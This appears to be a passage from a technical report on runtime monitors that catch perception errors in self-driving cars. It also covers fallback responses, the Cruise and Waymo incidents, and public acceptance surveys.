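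In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether monitors need activations at all. They trained two monitors, one on activations and one on information visible from outside the network, for each of two networks: LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around the car, and VAD, one of the two end-to-end planners that did badly in difficult traffic. They counted LaneSegNet as failing when its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average, and VAD as failing when its planned path differed from a human driver's by more than two metres on average over three seconds.

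| Information given to the monitor | AUROC, LaneSegNet | AUROC, VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (for VAD, also the car's motion and route command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The activations predicted failures, but the visible information predicted them better, and combining the two brought no clear gain. The comparison is a little unfair for VAD, because the planned path is part of what defines the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures that depend on things the outside monitor could not observe. The outside monitor still scored higher for paths that touched the edge of the road (0.818 against 0.780), and both scored about 0.70 for paths that passed within a metre of another road user.

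Some of the high scores came from recognising difficult manoeuvres. VAD's heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor given only the route command scored 0.795. Within sharp turns, where these errors were most frequent, every monitor performed close to chance.

The study used small monitors and recorded drives, and covered only two networks, so a better design might still extract more information from the activations. For now, the case for reading them looks weak. This suits a carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier and cannot look inside it, because it can monitor only the outputs. Either kind of monitor is unlikely to detect an error that leaves both activations and outputs looking normal.

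### Physics and time

A monitor can also check whether the output makes sense. Suppose the perception system places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a stationary car, then 15 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. She would have moved at 50 m/s, so at least one position must be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that flag objects that flicker in and out of view, bounding boxes of an unusual size for their place in the image, and breaches of highway code rules that have been written in formal logic.

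These checks catch phantom objects, sudden jumps and unstable labels. In Tempe, Uber's software was still switching labels for the woman when the car was roughly 50 metres away and had ample room to stop. A check for unstable labels might have raised an alarm in time, but it would also have to ignore harmless label changes for distant objects.

These checks miss errors that are steady and plausible. If the network never detects a pedestrian, for example, its output may still be consistent with the laws of physics. If it labels a scooter rider travelling at 5.6 m/s as a pedestrian, a rule that pedestrians move no faster than 4 m/s would catch the mistake, but the rule would also raise false alarms for runners who exceed that speed. Ferreira and colleagues note that checks based on this kind of knowledge seem to give more false alarms than other methods.

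A rule such as "a pedestrian cannot jump five metres" also needs a list of objects with positions to refer to, but an end-to-end network may produce only a path. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing formal rules for such learned systems an open challenge, and proposes defining the rules' terms through the network's internal representations instead.

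### A second sensor or a second network

If the camera network detects nothing on a crossing and the lidar measures something solid there, one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a camera network's output with lidar points, and others that look for missed objects by comparing detections from two cameras. A separate sensor is especially valuable because it can reveal a pedestrian the network has missed completely. But lidar measures shape and distance, so it cannot correct a misread speed limit, and thick fog can make both lidar and camera fail.

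Engineers can also run several separately built networks and compare their results. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show how far this can go. They calculate two numbers:

coverage = 1 − (share of objects that every network gets wrong),

certainty = 1 − (share of objects that at least one network gets wrong).

However the car combines the networks, its reliability lies between certainty (the share of cases every network gets right) and coverage (the share at least one gets right). Suppose 100 pedestrians cross the road. One network misses 10 of them and another misses 8, including 3 that both miss. Both networks detect the same 85 pedestrians, so certainty is 85%, and at least one network detects 97, so coverage is 97%. A car that accepts every detection from either network detects 97% of the pedestrians but also accepts the phantoms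 of both. Requiring both networks to agree reduces the phantoms but lowers detection to 85%.

Comparing the two networks raises an alarm for the 12 pedestrians that only one of them missed, but not for the 3 that both missed. If the misses were unrelated, the expected number of shared misses would be less than one (10% of 8%), so three would suggest a common weakness. With only two networks, a disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Yatbaz and colleagues add that looking for inconsistencies only works if enough of the outputs are correct to expose the wrong ones.

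Because each substitute misses different errors, some designs combine them. For instance, *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, 2026) pairs a function monitor with an anomaly monitor for perception. Ferreira and colleagues consider combinations promising, but the best choice of monitors is still an open question.

### Predicting the crash instead of the error

Most perception errors are harmless, so a monitor that reported all of them would interrupt many safe journeys. Some researchers instead train monitors to predict dangerous outcomes. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a thesis written with BMW, used recordings of disengagements, moments when the human driver had to take over. Its monitor combined the car's motion, planned paths and camera images, and predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. Even if a car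 ran such a monitor only once every ten seconds, that rate could mean 54 false alarms an hour.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) sets a much stricter limit. Its monitor, FusionMonitor, reads messages from every stage of the driving software: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's own planned path, and the commands to the steering and brakes. It converts each set of messages into a short list of numbers, combines the lists from the last ten frames, and scores the risk of a collision in the next three seconds from 0 to 1. The monitor is tiny by modern standards, with about 35,000 weights, and takes 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

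The experiments ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator with Apollo's perception running, so its real errors were part of the test. In one scenario, the car drove on a highway with six other vehicles that cut in or braked suddenly. In the other, it crossed an intersection without a protected right of way, among five other vehicles. In the test set, 25 of the 100 highway runs and 92 of the 177 intersection runs ended in a collision. A frame counted as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds.

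With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, FusionMonitor caught 17.6% of dangerous frames on the highway and 54.3% at the intersection. These averages are rather uncertain because results varied by about nine percentage points across three training runs. Older methods did worse. An autoencoder on the camera images caught 8.3% on the highway and 23.5% at the intersection, a set of safe-distance rules caught about 10% in both scenarios, and a simple estimate of the time to collision caught almost none.

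Cheng and colleagues then tried to fix the monitor's weaknesses. Their method, EvoEye, looks for simulated traffic in which the monitor's score is far from the true value, adds those runs to the training data, and retrains the monitor. They ran five rounds of this, with ten new runs in each. For comparison, they also retrained the monitor on randomly chosen runs and on runs from AVFuzzer, a program that searches for collisions.

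A separate hard set contains the collisions for which the original FusionMonitor did not raise three alarms in a row beforehand. The table gives the share of dangerous frames caught at the 1% setting.

| Monitor | Highway, whole test set | Highway, hard set | Intersection, whole test set | Intersection, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionMonitor | 17.6% | 1.7% | 54.3% | 6.3% |
| Retrained on random runs | 21.6% | 5.3% | 52.8% | 10.2% |
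| Retrained on AVFuzzer runs | 20.5% | 10.3% | 53.8% | 7.4% |
| Retrained by EvoEye | 22.0% | 13.9% | 55.8% | 11.5% |

FusionMonitor's performance collapsed on the hard set partly because the researchers chose the set from frames it had missed. The comparison among the retrained monitors is fairer. EvoEye's targeted search helped on the highway, where it caught more than twice as many hard frames as random retraining did, but its lead at the intersection was small. Even the best monitor missed more than 85% of the dangerous frames in the hard set.

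Most of this does not show up in AUROC. On the intersection runs, FusionMonitor's AUROC was 0.965 on the whole test set and 0.960 on the hard set, although its detection rate fell from 54.3% to 6.3%. AUROC depends on how the frames rank against each other, but the relevant measure for a car is how many of them pass the threshold it actually uses.

The alarms did not brake the simulated car, so the experiment does not show how many crashes the monitor would have prevented. Ferreira and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios with and without the monitor's interventions, then counting the crashes avoided and the unnecessary stops.

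### Why most alarms would be false

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms, because a car checks its surroundings very often. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If almost all of those checks happen in safe conditions, a 1% rate gives about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common danger is:

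share real = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of moments that are truly dangerous. At the simulated intersection, 8.7% of frames came just before a collision, and 79% of FusionMonitor's alarms were real. Now suppose that only 0.1% of moments are dangerous, which is 36 checks an hour. A monitor that catches 54% of them raises about 19 correct alarms among roughly 360 false ones:

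0.54 × 0.001 / (0.54 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 5%.

Even assuming that 0.1% of checks are dangerous is far too pessimistic for real traffic, because with a three-second warning period it would mean more than one collision an hour. If one such period occurred every 1,000 hours, the monitor would catch about 16 of the 30 dangerous checks in it but raise 360,000 false alarms over those 1,000 hours, so only one alarm in about 22,000 would be real. A monitor with these figures could not be allowed to stop the car at every alarm, though it might still help engineers choose which recordings to examine.

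Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a larger share of alarms real. If 0.1% of moments are dangerous and 54% of those are caught, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05% for half the alarms to be real. That is nearly twenty times lower than the rate in the experiment. But a stricter threshold catches fewer dangerous moments. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, FusionMonitor's detection rate on the highway fell from 47.0% to 17.6%.

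### Waiting for several alarms

Another remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 checks an hour, the car would act on a false alarm about once every 28 hours instead of 360 times an hour.

In practice, however, false alarms tend to come in bursts, because whatever triggers one is usually still there in the next frame. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The average burst then lasts five checks, so the same 360 false alarms form 72 bursts an hour, of which 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% last at least three checks. Requiring three alarms in a row would therefore leave 46 interruptions an hour, which is fewer than 72 but far more than one every 28 hours.

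Real dangers also last for many frames, so a monitor can miss some of those frames and still warn of a collision. At the 1% setting, FusionMonitor caught only 54.3% of dangerous frames at the intersection, yet it gave three alarms in a row before 82.6% of the collisions there and 33.3% of those on the highway. Requiring more alarms in a row means missing more collisions. At the looser 5% setting, FusionMonitor warned of 81.3% of highway collisions when a single alarm was enough, but only 34.7% when the researchers required ten in a row. The autoencoder's share fell from 97.3% to 12.0%, which suggests that many of its alarms were isolated.

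Waiting for more alarms also delays the car's response. At ten checks a second, the third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first and the tenth comes 0.9 seconds after it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres while waiting for the third alarm and 12.5 metres while waiting for the tenth. With the pedestrian 20 metres away, the car at the crossing has only 6 metres to spare, so it can wait for three alarms but not for ten.

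When FusionMonitor did give three alarms in a row at the 1% setting, they came about two seconds before the collision on average. That is enough time for a car at 50 km/h to brake hard and stop before a stationary obstacle. At 108 km/h, the obstacle would be 60 metres away and the car would need 64 metres to stop under the same braking, so it would still hit the obstacle, though at low speed.

### Does the monitor have the same blind spots?

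A learned monitor is trained on examples, just as the network is, and both training sets may be missing the same things. If neither includes a person in a dark rain cape, the network may fail to detect one and the monitor may give the scene a low risk score.

FusionMonitor is also limited because it gets all its information from Apollo's own messages. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the prediction module computes no path for her and the planning module continues straight ahead. The messages then consistently describe an empty road, and better training cannot help FusionMonitor detect a person who appears in none of them.

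Defenders of learned monitors can argue that the monitor has an easier task than the network, because it only has to recognise circumstances in which the network often fails, such as rain at dusk, rather than find the pedestrian. The results of Advani and colleagues support this, since simple information about speed and planned path predicted many of VAD's failures. The argument works for errors frequent enough to learn from, but offers little for rare ones. The near-random scores in sharp turns also show that knowing a situation is difficult isn't enough to tell when the network is wrong.

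Developers can also train the monitor on the network's mistakes, as EvoEye does. The rise from 1.7% to 13.9% on the hard highway set shows that this training can reduce some blind spots. But the search could vary only what the researchers had made adjustable, so it could not have revealed a problem with rain capes. On the highway, the adjustable features were 20 settings for the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of other vehicles.

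A different team could build the monitor using different data. Ferreira and colleagues say this lets safety specialists contribute and makes the design more varied. They also note that training the monitor and the network together can reduce some biases, and that a separately trained autoencoder may add others. A monitor developed separately could therefore still make the same errors as the network. Nagao and Machida's coverage figure can reveal this because it falls when two networks fail on the same objects, but it only covers objects that someone thought to include in the test.

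The most convincing answer is to give the monitor a source of information that the network doesn't use. For example, a lidar pulse reflects off a person in a rain cape even if the training set has no pictures of rain capes. A simple rule can compare those reflections with the network's list of objects without needing any training examples. But the rule cannot tell a person from a harmless object, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that a car that stopped for everything its sensors detected would be too cautious to be useful. An attacker might also try to deceive the network and its monitor together, and general-purpose monitors are poorly designed for that.

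## What should the car do when it suspects an error?

Most alarms from a runtime monitor are false, and a sudden stop in traffic can cause a crash, so engineers give the car a range of responses. The car starts with a mild response, which does little harm if the alarm was false, and moves to a harsher one if the suspicion persists or the possible danger is close.

### From a small correction to a full stop

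The mildest response is to correct the suspect value. If a pedestrian's measured position jumps five metres in a tenth of a second, the tracker can discard the new position and use one predicted from her earlier movement. The next measurement arrives a tenth of a second later, so a false alarm does little harm. But if the earlier positions were wrong, the software discards a correct measurement.

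The car can also rely more on another sensor. Suppose the camera puts a pedestrian at 24 metres and the radar puts her at 20. A common way to combine two distances d₁ and d₂ is to weight each by its typical error σ:

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If both sensors have a typical error (σ) of 1 metre, the result is 22 metres. If a monitor detects that the camera window has fogged, the software can raise the camera's σ to 3 metres, which moves the result to 20.4 metres. Some information has no substitute, though, such as the colour of a traffic light, which radar cannot detect.

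Slowing down helps with many kinds of doubt. With a half-second delay before braking, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h. Sometimes, though, slowing down is not enough. Waymo reported a safety defect of this kind to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

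If the car suspects an error in its main driving software, it can switch to a simpler controller that engineers have checked more thoroughly. It can also ask a remote human for advice, and it usually waits for the answer. Its last option is to stop.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states", each with its own response. The engineering consultancy Exponent lists them in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

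| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction that needs service | Finishes the day's work |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A malfunction that puts the driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system while steering out of places such as intersections |
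| 5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car that has lost more of its functions has less choice about where to stop. The scale covers only malfunctions that the car can detect, so an insufficiency in a network triggers none of the five states.

### A planner that proposes and a checker that can veto

Nobody can examine millions of weights and prove that a learned planner will never propose a dangerous path. Many designs therefore pair the planner with a much simpler program, an arrangement called doer-checker or Simplex. The planner proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds, and the checker tests the proposal against a few fixed rules. The car follows the proposal unless it fails, in which case the checker blocks it and a simple controller takes over, perhaps one that can only brake the car in its lane.

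The planner can then be as complicated as good driving requires, because the safety argument depends mainly on the checker and the simple controller. Both are small enough for engineers to test very thoroughly, and sometimes to prove correct. Waymo's separate layer for checking proposed paths follows the same general idea.

A veto is useful only if it comes while the simple controller can still prevent the crash, so the checker needs a rule for how close is too close. The best-known one comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

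d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It can count on braking at b or harder, while B is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers in the worst case. The last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

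Take two cars at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 7 and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is

6.95 + 0.25 + 15.86 − 12.08 ≈ 11 m.

If the gap falls below 11 metres, the rear car must begin braking within half a second, at 7 m/s² or harder, until the gap is long enough again. As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot run into the front one. The required gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the rear car can count on only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the required gap grows to 23 metres, and in city traffic other drivers will keep moving into it. Other rules in the set cover sideways gaps, right of way and areas the car cannot see.

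The formula takes the gap and the front car's speed from perception, so a perception error can make the checker approve an unsafe path even though the mathematics is correct. Suppose the car ahead has stopped 15 metres away. The correct minimum gap is 23 metres, so the checker should already have ordered the car to brake. If perception wrongly reports that the car ahead is moving at 50 km/h, the checker requires only 11 metres and approves the path. By the time the gap has shrunk to 11 metres, the car can no longer stop, because braking alone takes 14 metres. If perception reports an empty road, there is no gap to measure and the checker approves any speed.

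### Giving the checker its own view of the road

One remedy is a second perception system that does not depend on the neural networks. The Connected Dependability Cage, the design with two paired monitors, includes one. Aslam describes two levels of response.

At the first level, several different networks each produce a list of objects. A monitor compares the lists within a zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one network's result for an object's class, distance or size differs too much from the others', the software leaves that network out of the combined result.

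At the second level, the other monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, a switch replaces all the networks with a program that does no learning. This program groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The resulting description of the scene is crude, but it lets the car continue under restrictions or stop. If the car cannot resolve the problem, an operator in a remote control centre can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive it from there.

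Aslam tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor's training data included no one in that posture, so it raised an alarm and the car stopped. After engineers retrained the perception network on the recording of this test, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

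These are only demonstrations, since Aslam gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Two networks that disagree cannot form a majority, so the tests barely exercised the voting. Recognising a person in a scene from the training set is also weak evidence that the network now recognises people lying on roads in general. Most importantly, the tests did not include the switch to the simpler program. It is still unknown whether that program could guide a car safely at speed, and a person lying down might not fit its cylinder.

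### Why stopping is not always safe

A lift can stop when something breaks, which engineers call a fail-safe design. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger, and so is everyone behind it. A driver approaching at 108 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 metres while braking. If a bend limits the view to less than 109 metres, the driver will probably hit the stationary car or swerve around it.

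Automated cars therefore need to be fail-operational, meaning that enough of the system keeps working after a failure to take the car somewhere safe. Slowing gently from 108 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. Throughout that time the car needs power, steering, brakes and enough perception to change lanes without hitting anyone. A backup that can only brake is not sufficient on such a road.

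The safest place to stop also depends on the situation. Stopping in the traffic lane might be acceptable on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing or outside a fire station. Moving to the roadside usually reduces the risk, but after a collision it can be the most dangerous choice.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

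While the pedestrian was in front of the taxi, it accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that California law required the taxi to slow down.

The Nissan hit the woman at 35 km/h without braking. Cruise's system had detected and tracked both of them correctly. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own.

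The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the taxi's lane. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact. By then the system was detecting her only intermittently, and it sent its first braking command about half a second later. The taxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her at 30 km/h.

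Exponent, which Cruise had hired, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The latter is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi had about two seconds to start braking in time.

The taxi braked hard and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. It should have stayed there, but it set off again a twentieth of a second later. It was carrying out what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

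Two errors led to that decision. Cruise's software chose its response partly according to where the car had been hit, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side collision. If it had recorded a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

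The other error was in the map, which had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and had no need to move, but because of the label, the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres and reached 12 km/h. A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Koopman reports that the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres. It ended early because her body held back the car, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. This mismatch triggered a safeguard for malfunctions, which put the system into a degraded state and stopped the car, although no software had recognised that a person was there. The taxi came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs, and she survived with severe injuries.

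Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash, and the taxi was not in any of the five degraded states just before it. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable label did not matter after the impact, because Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. The wrong position was enough to cause the car's mistaken response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) summarises the investigation as showing that a measure intended to improve safety went wrong because the car had not detected the woman underneath it.

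In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that an updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. Koopman recommends a broader rule, under which a car that may have hit a person does not move until a remote human has confirmed that it is safe. This seems better because the software doesn't have to work out what kind of collision has occurred. The car may block a lane for some minutes unnecessarily, but that is less serious than moving when it shouldn't, which can kill someone.

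However, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about driverless taxis blocking roads and emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over in response, although the published investigation doesn't confirm it.

### Asking a human

The Cruise taxi sent a request to remote staff in Arizona but began moving without waiting for an answer. The staff only answered such requests, and they could not have reacted within the few seconds that the dragging lasted. Remote assistance suits problems that can wait, such as a blocked lane or a confusing set of cones.

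The right response also depends on how many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked remote staff for confirmation before it crossed. Waymo had introduced this precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

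According to testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars managed fairly well at first, but they sent more and more requests as the blackout continued into the evening. Waymo has not published how many staff were working, but a made-up example shows how quickly such a system can fail. If 20 people each answer a question in 30 seconds, they can handle 40 questions a minute. The cars hardly wait if they send 30 questions a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one waits 15 minutes for its answer. The stopped cars add to the congestion, which can lead other cars to ask for help.

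The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. At a state hearing in January, Waymo acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

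A car that waits for advice also needs a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights. An earthquake or a large fire could do the same. Even with enough staff and a good connection, answering requests one at a time may not clear the road. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the driverless taxis were blocking each other. Someone has to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

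Waymo paused the service during the blackout and told its cars to pull over. It has since changed the software so it can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check at intersections where traffic is least predictable, and it does not help with emergencies that Waymo has not anticipated. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

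### Correcting a whole fleet

A company that owns its cars can correct a mistake in all of them within days, without waiting for owners to visit a garage. It can also stop using them in conditions they handle badly, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway rides. Some months earlier, in July 2026, Waymo had filed a safety recall concerning cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

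An update can spread a new mistake as fast as a fix. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

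Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. An August update changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The violations came from the combination of the feature and the new prediction method, neither of which was obviously dangerous in itself.

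The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h and then passed a bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The formal safety recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

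By late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 23 violations, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Government Technology describes an earlier case in which a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides when children are traveling to and from school.

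One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

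Even a perfect correction for the August update might not have prevented this incident. The car asked for confirmation even though it was a clear day and the bus had flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The human check meant to resolve the doubt then introduced the error. Waymo could reduce this risk by treating a remote answer as fallible, like any other measurement, and keeping the car stopped as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm.

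On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the correction had worked and what caused the incidents that followed it. The agency states that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

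The timing of the incidents shows that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it. The period after the rollout was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the rollout. If there had been 10 incidents in those 8 weeks and 20 in the next 24 weeks of school, two thirds would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by a third. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered in each period and the share they passed illegally.

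Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

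## Does public acceptance depend on how errors are handled?

One argument for better error handling is that public acceptance depends on it. This argument rests on three claims. There is fairly good evidence for the first, that people tolerate less from a machine than from a human driver. The evidence is mixed for the second, that people judge self-driving cars by their visible failures. The third, that a company can make these failures rarer only by catching errors in time, is too strong.

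Acceptance can also mean several things. People may say they would ride in a driverless car, actually ride in one, or merely tolerate them on their street.

### Stated attitudes and actual use

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. Only 5% had ever ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

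In January 2025, 13% of US drivers surveyed by the motoring association AAA said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure, according to My Central Oregon's *AAA*. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* puts the sample at 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, but F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) puts it at more than 1,000 drivers.

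People also worry about hacking, but the available figures are old. According to an AAA fact sheet (2020), 49% of respondents wanted to know how vulnerable the cars would be to hacking, and 51% wanted to know about safety laws. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation throughout that period. The foundation's earlier study, *Users' Trust in and Concerns about Automated Driving Systems*, used a 2018 survey and found that people who distrusted the cars worried more about hacking. They also worried more about everything else on the list, including distraction and privacy, so fear of hacking may partly reflect general distrust.

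Use of driverless taxis can grow quickly while most people remain afraid of them, because a taxi service needs only a small share of the population as customers. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, about five times as many as a year earlier. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that just 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless service, and that most doubted such services were safe.

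These surveys provide much less information about people outside the cars, such as construction workers or children crossing the road, who cannot choose which cars pass them the way a passenger can choose another taxi. People can also support the technology without being satisfied with its safety. In a poll reported by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

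### Do visible failures change opinion?

AAA has asked about fear for years, so its results can be compared with the dates of well-known crashes.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid | Major crash since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber, Tempe (March 2018) |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise, San Francisco (October 2023) |
| 2025 | 61% | |

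The 2018 rise in fear, reported in Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), fits the argument well, but the later figures do not. ITS Digest's *AAA* (2023) reports that fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. That rise came months before the Cruise crash, and fear was slightly lower in the first survey after the crash. If each survey has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 4.4 × √2 ≈ 6 points. The two large rises are therefore probably real, but the small declines after 2023 may be due to chance.

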